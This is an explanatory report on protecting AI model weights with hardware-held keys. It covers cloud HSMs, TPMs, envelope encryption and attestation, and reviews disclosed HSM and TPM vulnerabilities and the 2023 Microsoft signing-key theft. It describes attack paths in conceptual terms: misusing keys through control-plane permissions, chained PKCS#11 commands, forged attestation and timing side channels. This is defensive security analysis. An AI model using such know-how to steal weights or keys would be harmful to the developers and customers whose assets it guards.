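# Hardware key custody for AI model weights: what HSM and TPM failures in the cloud show

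## How keys in hardware protect data in a cloud

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model. They take a great deal of computing power to produce but almost none to copy, and anyone with a copy and suitable computers can run the model. A developer can guard against theft by encrypting the weights, and must then protect a short key instead of a very large file. Key custody means the arrangements that determine where that key is kept, who may use it and who may change those rules.

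Hardware for guarding keys is widely available, and cloud providers rent it out. In a cloud, however, the same administrative interfaces can control the key, the encrypted file and the computers that need both. An attacker who takes over those interfaces may be able to use the key without touching the device that holds it. The remaining protection then depends on what the hardware does and what it leaves to the software around it.

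### Hardware security modules and key management services

A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant device that holds cryptographic keys and performs operations with them on request. A program sends the HSM some data and names a key, and the HSM encrypts, decrypts or signs the data and returns the result. *Hardware Security Module (HSM)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, covers both safeguarding keys and processing data with them. *Use Secure Cloud Key Management Practices* (2024), guidance from the US security agencies NSA and CISA, recommends HSMs for keys that encrypt highly sensitive data. According to the two agencies, an HSM's physical defenses leave an attacker little chance of copying out a key unless its settings allow export. The owner of an HSM can sometimes choose such settings.

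An HSM typically serves many callers, and in a cloud a key management service (KMS) usually controls their access by checking each request to use a key against a policy. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, keeps its customers' top-level keys in HSMs validated under FIPS 140-3, a US government standard for cryptographic equipment, and customers must call the KMS to use those keys. Not every key in a KMS is protected by an HSM. Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service encryption* lists software-protected keys, hardware-protected keys and keys in an external system, all available through the same service.

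Cloud providers store copies of hardware-protected keys outside the hardware, but only in encrypted form. AWS keeps encrypted key material in ordinary durable storage, and the plaintext exists only inside an HSM while the key is in use. Google encrypts each customer's hardware-protected key under a wrapping key that belongs to the HSMs in one location, then encrypts that wrapping key under a master key. Google Cloud offers no interface for viewing or exporting decrypted key material. AWS transmits none through its KMS operations, except between HSMs when a customer has set up a key in several regions.

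Customers may also share the hardware. NSA and CISA distinguish shared HSMs, where the provider's software alone separates one customer's data from another's, from partitioned HSMs, which give each customer a logically separate area with its own administrators. A dedicated HSM removes the risk from other customers but makes the customer fully responsible for running the device properly. NSA and CISA count that responsibility as a risk for an organization without the staff to handle it.

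### Trusted Platform Modules, physical and virtual

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) has a narrower job. It is a component of one computer, either a separate chip on the mainboard or a function built into another chip such as the processor. NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) describes how it can tie a key to that computer and to the software the computer started. As the firmware, the bootloader and the operating system load, the machine computes a hash of each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the component changes. The TPM folds every hash into a register:

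new register value = Hash(old register value, hash of the component)

The final value therefore depends on all the components and their loading order. Microsoft's disk encryption product, BitLocker, uses this record. The TPM releases the disk's encryption key only if the disk is in the right machine and the startup record matches the expected one. A thief who removes the disk, or starts the machine with altered software, gets only encrypted data.

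The check applies only at startup, so an intruder who gets into the machine after a clean start finds the disk already unlocked. NSA calls the TPM "an observer by design" because it records measurements but does not itself stop anything from loading. In November 2024, the agency knew of no finished product that could use TPM records and lists of trustworthy software to decide continuously whether a running machine should keep its network access.

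Cloud customers mostly rent virtual machines. Many of these can run on one physical computer under a hypervisor, the program that operates them and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine can have a virtual TPM. Trusted Computing Group's *What is a virtual Trusted Platform Module (vTPM)?*, from the industry body behind the TPM specifications, describes this as a software version of the chip that relies on the hypervisor's isolation. It can work much like a physical TPM. Google Cloud's *Shielded VM overview* describes a virtual TPM that records the startup sequence and releases stored keys only if that sequence checks out. Some providers connect the virtual TPM to a physical one in the host, and others use software with no such link. The US Defense Department requires computers to have a TPM, and the NSA does not accept a virtual TPM as meeting that requirement if it has no link to any hardware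 security technology. A customer who relies on a virtual TPM also relies on the provider's hypervisor and whoever administers it.

### Envelope encryption: two terabytes and 32 bytes

Weights are too large to send through an HSM. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Google's KMS accepts at most 64 kibibytes (65,536 bytes) per encryption or decryption request, so passing the whole model through it would take about 30 million requests. Google Cloud's *Envelope encryption* explains that the limit exists because Google designed the service to manage keys that encrypt other keys.

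Envelope encryption is the standard way around this. It uses a data key to encrypt the data and a second key, held in the KMS, to encrypt the data key. If W stands for the weights, d for the data key and k for the key in the KMS, then storage holds two items:

Encrypt(d, W), which is 2 terabytes long, and Encrypt(k, d), which is tiny.

The data key d is 32 bytes long, as the common AES-256 cipher requires. The process for the trillion-parameter model is as follows.

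1. The developer's software obtains a new data key. Google recommends generating it locally. In the arrangement that AWS's *Generate data keys* sets out, the KMS generates it and returns one plaintext copy and one copy encrypted under k.
2. The software encrypts the 2 terabytes with the data key, then erases the plaintext data key from memory.
3. The developer stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, often side by side, since neither is readable without k.
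4. When a machine has to run the model, it sends the encrypted data key to the KMS. The KMS checks that the machine has permission, an HSM unwraps the 32 bytes, and the KMS returns them in plaintext.
5. The machine decrypts the 2 terabytes itself and loads the weights into memory.

The HSM never handles the weights, so the last step, decrypting them with the data key, happens outside it. AWS says that its KMS does not store, manage or track data keys, and that customers must use and manage them outside the KMS. It advises removing the plaintext data key from memory as soon as possible. Removing the key protects weights less than it protects a document that someone opens and closes, because a machine serving a model needs the decrypted weights for as long as it is running.

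The arrangement also makes the KMS key easy to replace, because a developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte data key and not the 2 terabytes of weights. But replacing the KMS key does not help if the data key has already leaked, because the data key itself stays the same. A thief who has both the data key and the encrypted weights can decrypt them on any computer without the KMS. Encrypting the model again under a new data key would protect only the copies that the thief has not yet taken.

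### Control plane and data plane

Cloud providers divide their interfaces into a control plane, which people and programs use for administrative changes to identities, permissions and resources, and a data plane, which they use to work with stored data and keys. For example, asking a KMS to unwrap a data key is a data-plane request, while giving a colleague's account permission to make that request is, in most designs, a control-plane change.

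Azure Key Vault Managed HSM, Microsoft's service for customers who want their own HSMs in the Azure cloud, separates permission to manage an HSM from permission to use its keys. Azure's general permission system governs the control plane, where an administrator can create or delete an HSM. A separate list of roles, enforced by the HSM itself, governs the keys. Someone who administers a customer's whole Azure subscription can therefore delete the HSM but cannot use its keys or grant anyone else the right to use them. In Microsoft's ordinary key vaults, the control plane also covers updates to a vault's access policies, according to Microsoft's *Provide access to Key Vault keys, certificates, and secrets*.

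The separation in Managed HSM has an exception for users with the Global Administrator role in Entra, Microsoft's identity system. They can assign the HSM's administrator role even if they hold no role on the HSM. Microsoft says it designed this so that customers can set up an HSM and recover access to it, and it warns them to treat such roles as highly privileged.

AWS reaches a similar result from the opposite starting point. Each key must have exactly one key policy, and no one, including the key's creator, may use the key without explicit permission. The default settings then grant those permissions. When a customer creates a key through AWS's web console, the policy in AWS's *Default key policy* separates key users, who can encrypt and decrypt, from key administrators, who can manage the key but cannot use it. AWS warns that administrators can change the policy to give themselves and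 others permissions it did not originally contain. The separation guards against mistakes and makes abuse visible, since someone has to change the policy first. It does not stop an attacker who has an administrator's account unless another control prevents the change or someone notices it in time.

Providers have a reason to build in such powers. AWS warns that if a key's policy names only one user and the customer later deletes that user, the key becomes unmanageable and the customer has to ask AWS support for help. A developer that loses the only key to its only copy of a model loses the model. Someone must therefore be able to restore access after an accident, but an attacker who steals that person's credentials can use them to gain access too.

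### Trusted execution environments and attestation

Envelope encryption leaves the weights readable in the memory of the machine that runs them. On an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor, or an attacker who controls it, can read that memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor whose memory is meant to be unreadable to the operating system and the cloud operator. Processing data inside a TEE is called confidential computing. *HSM and TPM Failures in Cloud* (Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo, 2025) gives the example of Azure's confidential virtual machines, in which a feature of AMD processors encrypts each virtual machine's memory and shields it from the hypervisor. The paper also notes that researchers have recovered secrets from such environments by measuring a processor's power consumption, and that all the protection depends on a core of trusted hardware and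 software being sound and correctly configured.

A TEE is of little use for key custody unless the party holding the key can tell that it is dealing with one. Attestation provides the evidence, in the form of a statement, signed by hardware, of which software is running on that hardware. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the Internet Engineering Task Force (an internet standards body), separates three roles. An attester produces evidence about itself, a verifier checks the evidence against a policy, and a relying party uses the result to decide whether to trust the attester. For model weights, the attester would be the machine that is to run the model, and the relying party would be the service that controls the data key. Releasing a key only to a machine whose attestation matches an approved value is called attested key release.

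When a key is released only after attestation, a stolen password is not enough to get it, because the caller must also be running approved software on genuine hardware. But if the control plane can alter the list of approved software, an attacker in the control plane could add their own. Attestation also identifies software without showing that it is free of flaws, so an approved program will pass even if an attacker can make it release the weights.

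### Key extraction and key misuse

An attacker can defeat a protected key in two ways. In key extraction, the attacker obtains a copy of the key. In key misuse, the attacker gets the hardware to use the key for their own purpose while the key stays inside. A provider's promise that no one can export a key from its HSMs covers only extraction.

Suppose an attacker has copied the 2-terabyte model's encrypted weights and encrypted data key from storage, and has also taken over an account with permission to decrypt. The attacker's request to the KMS looks like one from a legitimate machine, so the KMS approves it. The HSM unwraps the data key, and the attacker gets a copy and can decrypt the model. The provider has still kept its promise, because the key in the HSM has not moved. The promise never covered data keys, which normally leave the KMS in plaintext.

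Keeping the top-level key in hardware still limits what an attacker can do. Someone who extracted the key could unwrap every data key ever encrypted under it on their own computers, where the developer could neither log the activity nor stop it. An attacker who can only misuse the key must send each request through the KMS, where the developer can log it and withdraw the permission. For a database of millions of separately encrypted records, that may limit the loss to the records the attacker reached before anyone noticed. It doesn't limit the loss for weights encrypted under a single data key, because one successful request unwraps that key. A developer could split the model into a thousand pieces, each with its own data key, so that an attacker would need a thousand requests. But a legitimate machine loading the model would need the same thousand, so the number of requests alone would not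 reveal the attack.

HSMs also sign things, such as software updates, login tokens and payments, so an attacker can misuse one without decrypting anything. An attacker who gets the HSM to sign a false document does not need the signing key.

### The 2025 taxonomy and its evidence

Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo classify the ways in which cloud HSMs and TPMs fail, and believe they are the first to organize documented cases into a single taxonomy. It has four classes. Misconfiguration covers badly set permissions, firewalls and storage. Interface abuse covers attackers who remotely call sensitive operations, such as exporting or deleting a key. Privilege escalation covers attackers who gain administrator-level access to the device or its keys. Multi-tenancy covers leaks between customers who share equipment. The paper's main argument is that attackers can go through the permissions and interfaces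 around the device, so they do not need to break the encryption or open the device.

AWS and Microsoft's documentation of their permission systems makes this argument plausible, but the incidents in the paper are much weaker evidence for it. Neither of the two detailed case studies shows an HSM or a TPM failing. In the 2019 breach of the US bank Capital One, the attacker used temporary credentials for the bank's AWS account to reach stored data. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo say only that these credentials "potentially" also gave access to the KMS and to HSM operations, depending on the credentials' permissions.

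The other case is ChaosDB, a vulnerability in Azure's Cosmos DB database service that the security company Wiz disclosed in 2021. Wiz's researchers used a notebook feature, which Microsoft had turned on by default for new users, to reach credentials meant for Microsoft's internal use. With those credentials, they could retrieve the primary keys of other customers' databases. Microsoft disabled the feature and told customers to replace their keys, and there was no evidence that anyone besides the researchers had exploited the flaw. ChaosDB was a serious failure to separate customers from one another, but it is not evidence of how well an HSM protects keys, because these were database access keys that the service's own management interfaces could return.

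The most alarming example has the least evidence. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo write that in 2023 attackers used interface vulnerabilities at "a major cloud provider" to extract keys from a cloud HSM. That would be a real case of key extraction and the most important one in the paper, but they name neither the provider nor a source. They also state more generally that attackers have extracted keys remotely through weak HSM interfaces, but they cite a press release about a survey on interface security incidents of every kind. The other figures are similarly broad. In one survey, 61% of organizations reported a cloud security incident within a year, but that figure doesn't show how many of those incidents, if any, involved a protected key.

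The rest of the evidence comes from laboratory research. The Heckler study showed that a malicious hypervisor could break the isolation of virtual machines in TEEs by sending them carefully chosen interrupts, the signals that make a processor pause one task to deal with another. Shaikh and Fernandes e Fizardo conclude that virtual TPMs protecting such machines are exposed too. This research is better evidence about the technology than the surveys are, but it demonstrates what an attacker who controls the hypervisor could do and does not document an attack on a cloud customer.

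The classes are also a weak guide to how safe a set of weights is, because they describe how an attacker got in but not whether the attacker took the key or only used it. Those two cases need completely different remedies. One intrusion can also easily belong to several classes. ChaosDB, for example, combined a risky default setting, an interface flaw, an escalation of privileges and a leak between customers.

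Each case can be examined by asking where the key was, who could order its use or grant themselves permission to do so, and where the protected material was unencrypted. In ChaosDB, the database keys were within reach of the service's management interfaces, anyone with the right internal credentials could request them, and the database returned readable data to anyone who presented a valid key. For the 2-terabyte model, the top-level key is in an HSM, but the people who can order its use include every administrator who can rewrite its policy, and the model is unencrypted in the memory of each machine that runs it.

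## Flaws found inside HSMs and TPMs

The case studies in the 2025 taxonomy contain no failure of an HSM or a TPM, but security researchers have found serious flaws in both. In 2019, two researchers at Ledger took complete control of a certified HSM. In 2025, Entrust fixed flaws that Google researchers had found in its HSM appliances. In 2026, Intel researchers found two flaws in TPM code that many manufacturers build on. Each team told the vendors before the details became public, and the vendors issued fixes. These cases are good evidence of what an attacker could do, but none is a known theft.

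### The ProtectServer HSM, 2019

In *Everybody be cool, this is a robbery!*, Bédrune and Campana (2019) described testing one model of HSM for Ledger, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets. They did not name the manufacturer, but Gemalto soon confirmed that the device was its SafeNet ProtectServer, models PSI-E2 and PSE2. The HSM was validated at Level 3 of FIPS 140-2, the predecessor of FIPS 140-3, according to *A Hardware Security Module is found not immune to hacking* (2019), a memo from CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer security team.

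The HSM was a card inside an ordinary server. Bédrune and Campana assumed that an attacker had already taken over the server and could send requests to the card, but had no credentials to log in to it. HSMs exist to prevent an attacker in that position from ever obtaining a key.

Programs send requests to the HSM through PKCS #11, a standard programming interface for cryptographic devices. The manufacturer also let customers write modules that run on the HSM, and the researchers used this feature to study their own test device. It ran a Linux kernel released in 2009, and the main process, which handled all outside communication, had full privileges. The researchers then sent the HSM large numbers of randomly altered requests, a technique called fuzzing, and concentrated on functions that need no login. Ledger's *Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!* (2019), an English summary of the work,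 reports roughly 14 vulnerabilities, all of them memory-handling errors. One let a person without credentials run their own code on the HSM. The researchers used the custom modules only to find the flaws, and an attacker would not have needed them.

The HSM encrypted the sensitive objects in its storage with a single key stored in one of its own components. Code running on the HSM could read that key, so the researchers were able to copy the storage and decrypt all the secrets elsewhere. They also found a flaw in how the HSM checked signatures on firmware updates, which let them install altered firmware. This firmware remained in place through later updates and made the random number generator predictable.

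Gemalto fixed the flaws with a firmware update, which protects a clean device but would not remove altered firmware that someone had already installed. CERT-EU warned that HSMs with such hidden changes could plausibly be in use in critical infrastructure, though it offered no evidence of any.

A predictable random number generator would be especially damaging for model weights. In AWS envelope encryption, the KMS generates the data key. If an HSM altered in this way generated the data key for the 2-terabyte model, an attacker who knew about the alteration could work out the key and decrypt a stolen copy without sending any requests to the KMS. The attacker could also work out any replacement key that the same HSM generated.

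It is unclear how far the result applies to other HSMs. In the abstract of their conference talk, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (2019), the researchers said that major banks and large cloud providers commonly use the vendor's products. That claim is about the vendor, not this model specifically, and there is no public evidence that a cloud provider kept its customers' keys in a ProtectServer. Ledger cautioned that security may differ a lot between vendors, and even between models from the same vendor. It added that independent teams rarely test HSMs because they are expensive and usually locked away. The small number of published flaws is therefore weak evidence that HSMs are safe.

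### Permitted commands that reveal a key

The ProtectServer flaws were mistakes in one vendor's code, but older research examines devices that work as designed. In 2003, Jolyon Clulow showed that the rules of PKCS #11 could allow a series of permitted commands to reveal a key the device was supposed to keep secret.

The problem arises when an HSM lets the same key both encrypt other keys for export and decrypt ordinary data for a user. Both uses are legitimate, and owners need encrypted exports to back up keys or move them to another HSM. But the device has no reliable way to distinguish an exported key from ordinary data, so it may decrypt the exported key and return it in plaintext. Each command is harmless by itself, so checking commands one at a time reveals nothing wrong. In 2010, Matteo Bortolozzo and colleagues built a tool that automatically searched for sequences of commands that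 expose keys this way, and they found vulnerable commercial devices. In 2019, Ledger still listed the problem among the design weaknesses of PKCS #11, along with the standard's support for obsolete ciphers.

The usual remedy is to prevent any key that protects other keys from decrypting ordinary data. Cloud key management services partly achieve this by offering customers far fewer operations, with no command for exporting a top-level key in plaintext. A developer that rents a dedicated HSM and uses it through PKCS #11 has to choose safe settings itself.

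Strict interface rules protect only the top-level key. In envelope encryption, the device normally releases a data key in plaintext when it receives a permitted request. Clulow would have counted that release as a successful attack.

### Entrust nShield appliances, 2025

Entrust's nShield Connect is a network appliance that contains a small server and a separate HSM card, which holds the keys. The flaws affected the nShield Connect XC, nShield 5c and nShield HSMi. Entrust published its security advisory in August 2025, and the public vulnerability records followed in December. These records refer to an advisory from researchers at Google.

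The records describe an appliance that an intruder could open and alter without the owner noticing. NVD's *CVE-2025-59703 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a way to reach the internal components without leaving tamper evidence, the visible damage that should show the owner that someone has opened the box. An attacker with elevated privileges could also falsify the appliance's tamper events, according to releasealert.dev's *CVE-2025-59702*. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-59701* (2025) reports that the appliance's disk was unencrypted, so an intruder could read and change its contents. GCVE's *GHSA-7gqq-6vwr-4g3v* (2025) describes a lasting firmware change that could affect how the appliance starts up.

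Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory* (2025) is more reassuring. Testers used a USB port on the front panel to get into the server part of the appliance, but they did not reach the HSM card or its keys. Entrust states that the flaws do not let anyone log in to the card or run unauthorized code on it. An attacker would need physical access to the appliance and time to work on it. Entrust had received no reports of attacks on customers. Its software update blocks the testers' USB attack, and new units ship with the update installed.

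The two accounts are compatible because the vulnerability records are about the box and Entrust's assurance is about the card inside it. None of the records reports that anyone extracted a key. But Entrust's assurance covers only the confidentiality and integrity of what the card holds, not whether someone who had altered the box could misuse keys by interfering with the requests that pass through it to the card.

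The official severity scores are a poor guide here. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the missing tamper evidence as critical, with a score of 9.1 out of 10. The standard scoring formula gives at most 7.6 to a flaw that requires physical access, so whoever assigned the 9.1 seems to have treated this one as exploitable over a network. CERT.hr's entry for the unencrypted disk records the need for physical access and gives a score of 4.1.

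For a developer that keeps its keys in a cloud, these flaws would be useless to an attacker who had taken over the control plane remotely. They would matter if the attacker were a data center employee or a state agency able to intercept equipment on its way to the data center. The developer would have difficulty noticing such an attack, because cloud customers never see the devices that hold their keys and rely on the provider to inspect them.

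### What FIPS 140 certification establishes

FIPS 140 sets four levels of security for cryptographic equipment. A laboratory tests a particular version of a device against the requirements for one level, and the US and Canadian governments then validate the result. A certificate gives a buyer independent confirmation that the device uses approved algorithms, controls access to its functions and has the physical protections that its level requires.

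The ProtectServer had a Level 3 certificate, but Bédrune and Campana still extracted all its keys through software. CERT-EU concluded that compliance with a well-known standard does not guarantee that an HSM "is actually secure". Certification tests mainly check that required features are present and work as documented. Finding unknown programming errors requires different methods, and the researchers did it by sending the device input that no legitimate program would send.

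Certification also depends on assumptions about where the device is. In its reply to the nShield findings, Entrust argued that FIPS 140-2, FIPS 140-3 and Common Criteria, an international certification scheme, all require customers to install such HSMs in physically secure places. That is a fair reply to a customer who left an HSM in an open office, but a certificate based on the assumption that the building keeps attackers out should not reassure a developer worried about a dishonest person inside the data center.

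A FIPS certificate applies to a specific version of a specific device. A firmware update that repairs a flaw creates a new version, which may need its own validation, so an organization that must use certified equipment may have to choose between the certified version and the repaired one. The certificate also does not cover the permission system of the cloud around the HSM. If an administrator rewrites a key policy and a thief then has the data key unwrapped, the HSM has worked correctly and its certificate remains valid. A FIPS certificate is therefore almost no evidence of whether the hardware protects weights from an attacker in the control plane.

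### Microsoft's Azure Integrated HSM

One cloud provider has given a substantial answer to Ledger's complaint about the lack of independent information. In 2026, Microsoft published the firmware of the Azure Integrated HSM, a security chip it designed and builds into every new Azure server. Microsoft's *Enforcing trust and transparency* describes the release, which came with an outside audit report from a program of the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. Microsoft also plans to publish the driver and the rest of the software. Customers and regulators can now look for flaws in the firmware themselves, whereas Bédrune and Campana had to reconstruct how the ProtectServer worked before they could test it.

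The chip also changes where keys are during use. A conventional cloud HSM is a central service that many servers call over a network, and Microsoft acknowledges that this creates a "shared blast radius", meaning that one failure can harm many customers. With a chip in each server, a virtual machine's keys are in the same server it runs on, and Microsoft designed the chip so that they never appear in the server's memory. Azure's central services still manage the keys and their policies.

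The certification status is less clear. Microsoft wrote that it had "engineered" the chip to meet FIPS 140-3 Level 3, which is a design goal. A month later, Menting (2026) stated in *The HSM Battle for the Cloud*, an analysis for the market research company ABI Research, that the chip was certified at Level 3, up from Level 2 in October 2025. Both statements can be true, but a customer who needs the certificate should check NIST's public list of validated devices.

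Microsoft's chip can prevent someone from copying a key out of a server's memory, but it cannot verify that the person who controls a virtual machine is its rightful owner. An intruder with sufficient rights could therefore still have the key used on their behalf. Policies also determine which keys reach which server, so Microsoft overstates the protection when it claims that customer control is now "enforced by silicon, not policy". Publishing the firmware makes key extraction less likely, because more people can find mistakes before an attacker does, but it has little effect on key misuse.

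### The 2026 flaws in the TPM reference code

The Trusted Computing Group publishes reference code with its TPM specifications, and manufacturers base their own products on that code. A mistake in it can therefore appear in TPMs from many companies. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (VU#431093) disclosed two such mistakes on August 11, 2026. Liran Perez, Zecharye Galitzky, Shai Sarfati and Yanai Moyal of Intel had reported them.

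Both flaws undermine how a TPM proves that it is genuine. A TPM contains an endorsement key, which identifies it as a real TPM. It also creates attestation keys, which it uses to sign the record of what software the machine started. Before another computer trusts such a signature, a certificate authority checks that the attestation key belongs to a TPM and issues a certificate for it. This process is secure only if the private half of the attestation key never leaves the TPM.

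The flaw CVE-2026-6726 lets an attacker obtain a certificate for a false key. The reference code did not properly separate two kinds of object in the TPM's memory, so a TPM could certify a key from outside as if it were stored inside. An attacker who holds the private half of a key certified this way can sign any startup record, and the signature will appear to come from a genuine TPM.

In TPMs affected by CVE-2026-6727, the time it takes to decrypt a message with an RSA key depends slightly on the message's contents. An attacker who sends many requests and times the responses can gradually recover the message. Trusted Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 RSA OAEP Timing Side-Channel Vulnerability* (2026) explains that this exposes private keys encrypted for import into the TPM. It also exposes the messages that certificate authorities send to a TPM, which gives an attacker another way to get a certificate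 for a false key.

An attacker needs privileged access to the TPM's command interface, which in practice usually means administrator rights on the machine. The Trusted Computing Group's severity scores for the timing flaw only partly reflect this requirement, and are 6.0 (medium) under one version of the scoring system and 8.3 (high) under a newer one. The requirement is less reassuring when a flaw undermines attestation than it is for many other software flaws, because attestation requires a signed startup record from a machine whose administrator may be an intruder. The people able to exploit these flaws are therefore the people attestation should detect, whereas many other flaws give an administrator little that they couldn't already do.

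#### Affected vendors and the slow path of a fix

The CERT Coordination Center lists 37 organizations. It marks AMD and Intel as affected and four others, including Meta, as unaffected. It marks the remaining 31, including AWS, Google and Microsoft, as "unknown", so their products may or may not contain the flaws.

Intel (2026) rated the false-certificate flaw as medium and listed its server firmware as affected. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* confirms that both flaws affect AMD's firmware TPMs, which run on the main processor package instead of a separate chip. Most of the processors it lists are for desktops, laptops and embedded devices. Its section on standard server processors includes only two small series, EPYC 4004 and 4005, and none of AMD's larger ones. AMD sent most of the fixes to computer manufacturers between May and July, before the public disclosure.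 Microsoft issued Windows updates for the false-certificate flaw, according to exploitDog's *CVE-2026-6726* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's entry.

A chip company's fix may take a long time to reach a machine after its release. Trusted Computing Group's *Extended VRT0010-11 Guidance* (2026) explains that the TPM's maker has to supply new firmware and the computer's maker a way to install it, and that neither has much practice because such updates are rare. Confirming that an update has worked can also be hard, because a remote operator would normally check a machine's software through attestation, which the faulty TPM itself produces. Newer TPMs can prove which firmware they are running without the operator having to trust that firmware, and the Trusted Computing Group has published a separate checking procedure for older ones.

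The guidance therefore advises services that check attestations to assume that any TPM may be affected. Where possible, they should rely on elliptic-curve endorsement keys instead of RSA ones, because the timing flaw does not affect elliptic-curve keys. After a TPM receives its update, they should revoke its attestation keys and issue new certificates, because an attacker may have obtained a false certificate before the update. They should also repeat the checks, since some TPMs can revert to older firmware.

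A service that cannot stop using RSA keys can reject answers that arrive after a deadline. The timing attack takes roughly one request for each bit the attacker wants to recover. If the fastest affected TPM in a data center needs 100 milliseconds per request and the deadline is 100 seconds, the attacker has time for 1,000 requests, fewer than half the number needed to recover a 2,048-bit message. This defense works only if the operator knows how fast all of its TPMs are.

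#### Software TPMs in the cloud

Like a TPM chip, a virtual TPM can inherit mistakes from the reference code. The administrator of a rented virtual machine can normally send commands to its virtual TPM, so an intruder who gained administrator rights might be able to exploit such a mistake to forge the machine's attestation without attacking the hypervisor.

Of the three largest cloud providers, only Google had a public bulletin for its own cloud among these records. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026) rates the false-certificate flaw as high severity and tells customers they need do nothing, because Google will update their systems during planned maintenance. The bulletin implies that some of Google's systems were affected but does not say how long they remained so after the disclosure. It also does not mention the timing flaw, possibly because a virtual TPM can leave RSA decryption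 to a general cryptographic library. The IBM-sponsored software TPM libtpms does so in its normal configuration, and its maintainer found no timing flaw there.

libtpms had also escaped the false-certificate flaw, and the way it did so is instructive. Its developers had repaired the same mistake under a vulnerability number from 2021, when they took it for a problem specific to libtpms. Every published version of the reference code still contained the mistake in 2026, so for about five years a public repair existed in one product while the manufacturers that relied on the reference code remained exposed.

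A provider can update thousands of virtual TPMs itself, which is much quicker than waiting for each computer manufacturer, but customers cannot inspect the result and must trust the provider. Using TEE attestation instead does not remove the problem. On the same day as the TPM disclosure, Google reported flaws in the firmware of Intel's TEE technology that could have let someone who controlled the host machine bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. Google had already updated its servers.

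TPMs have failed in similar ways before. In 2017, researchers found that an Infineon code library used in many TPMs generated RSA keys weak enough to break. In 2019, another team used timing measurements to recover signing keys from TPMs made by Intel and STMicroelectronics. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* concerns a 2025 flaw in the same reference code, which could have allowed an ordinary program to read data stored in the TPM. Given this history, it would be unwise to assume that the 2026 flaws are the last.

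### How much each kind of flaw exposes

A flaw in an HSM that serves many customers could expose all of their keys at once. Google's HSMs, for example, share a wrapping key with all the others in the same location. Nobody has reported a flaw like the ProtectServer's in them, but if there were one, code running on a single device might be able to use that wrapping key to read every customer's keys in that location. Later use of the stolen keys would not appear in the KMS logs. Every affected customer would need new top-level keys and new data keys, because the attacker could have unwrapped the old data keys.

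The damage from a TPM flaw is usually limited to one machine. An attacker may learn keys that the machine's TPM protects or forge its startup record, but other machines' TPMs have their own keys, and the attacker must break into each machine separately. If a KMS releases keys because of a forged record, it logs the request, but under the name of a machine that appears uncompromised.

For model weights, this difference is smaller than it looks. Suppose the 2-terabyte model runs on 500 machines, and the KMS gives the data key only to machines whose startup records match the approved software. An intruder starts altered software on one machine and presents a forged record, so the KMS releases the data key. The other 499 machines are unharmed, but the intruder can now decrypt the model they all run.

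## The signing key stolen from Microsoft, 2023

In May and June 2023, a hacking group used a signing key stolen from Microsoft to read the email of senior US officials. Unlike the HSM and TPM flaws of 2019 to 2026, which researchers found by testing, this was an actual theft, and the attacker had a copy of the key itself. An HSM probably didn't fail, because Microsoft's description of how it stored such keys at the time doesn't mention one. The case is useful mainly for working out which of Microsoft's problems an HSM would have solved.

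The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts. The Board reports that the intruders, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, have ties to the Chinese government. They got into mailboxes at 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Their victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the US ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. The Board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred".

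### How the forged logins worked

When someone logs in to an online service, an identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the person's browser presents to other services, such as email. The identity system signs the token with a private key, and the email service checks the signature with the matching public key. Microsoft (2023) explained in its analysis of the attack that the service accepts any token that passes this check. A thief with a copy of the private key can therefore use their own computer to make and sign a token in another person's name. The identity system is not involved, so it has no record of issuing the token.

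The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. On June 15, 2023, its security team noticed unusual access to its mail system, and the next day a rule written by its own staff triggered several alerts. The rule relied on a detailed log of mailbox access, which Microsoft supplied only to customers with a premium license. The Commerce Department had no such license, so Microsoft had not collected the log for that department and could not supply it afterwards.

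Microsoft's analysts first assumed that the group had stolen genuine tokens, probably from infected devices. By June 26, they had established that the tokens did not match any in Microsoft's records. The tokens had been signed with a key for consumer accounts, which no Microsoft system would have used for a login to a government mailbox.

### A seven-year-old key

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. It postponed the retirement because it had trouble strengthening the consumer key system, and its services still accepted the key more than two years later.

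Key rotation means replacing a key at regular intervals and no longer trusting the old one, so that a stolen copy soon becomes useless. Microsoft's identity system for businesses rotated its keys automatically. The consumer system was more than 20 years old and depended on staff to rotate keys by hand, which they did infrequently. In 2021, after a major cloud outage linked to this manual process, Microsoft stopped rotating consumer keys. It intended to automate the process but had not done so by 2023, and it had no alert for old keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the stolen key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept up manual rotation, finished the automation or set up such an alert.

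The outage makes the decision easier to understand, because a mistake in replacing a key can lock customers out immediately, while an old key does no visible harm until someone steals it. The developer of a large model would also be tempted to leave an old key in place, since a mistake with the key to its weights could stop every machine from loading the model. Automatic rotation reduces this temptation, because a procedure that runs every few weeks is less likely to go wrong than one that staff carry out rarely and by hand.

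### The flaw that opened business email

A stolen consumer key should have given access only to consumer accounts. Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traces the wider access to a change in 2018, when the company began publishing the public keys of its consumer and business systems in one place. Software that checked a token then had to confirm both that the signature was valid and that the key was authorized for that type of account. Microsoft's code library checked only the signature. When the mail system's developers adopted the combined list in 2022, they assumed the library made both checks and added none of their own.

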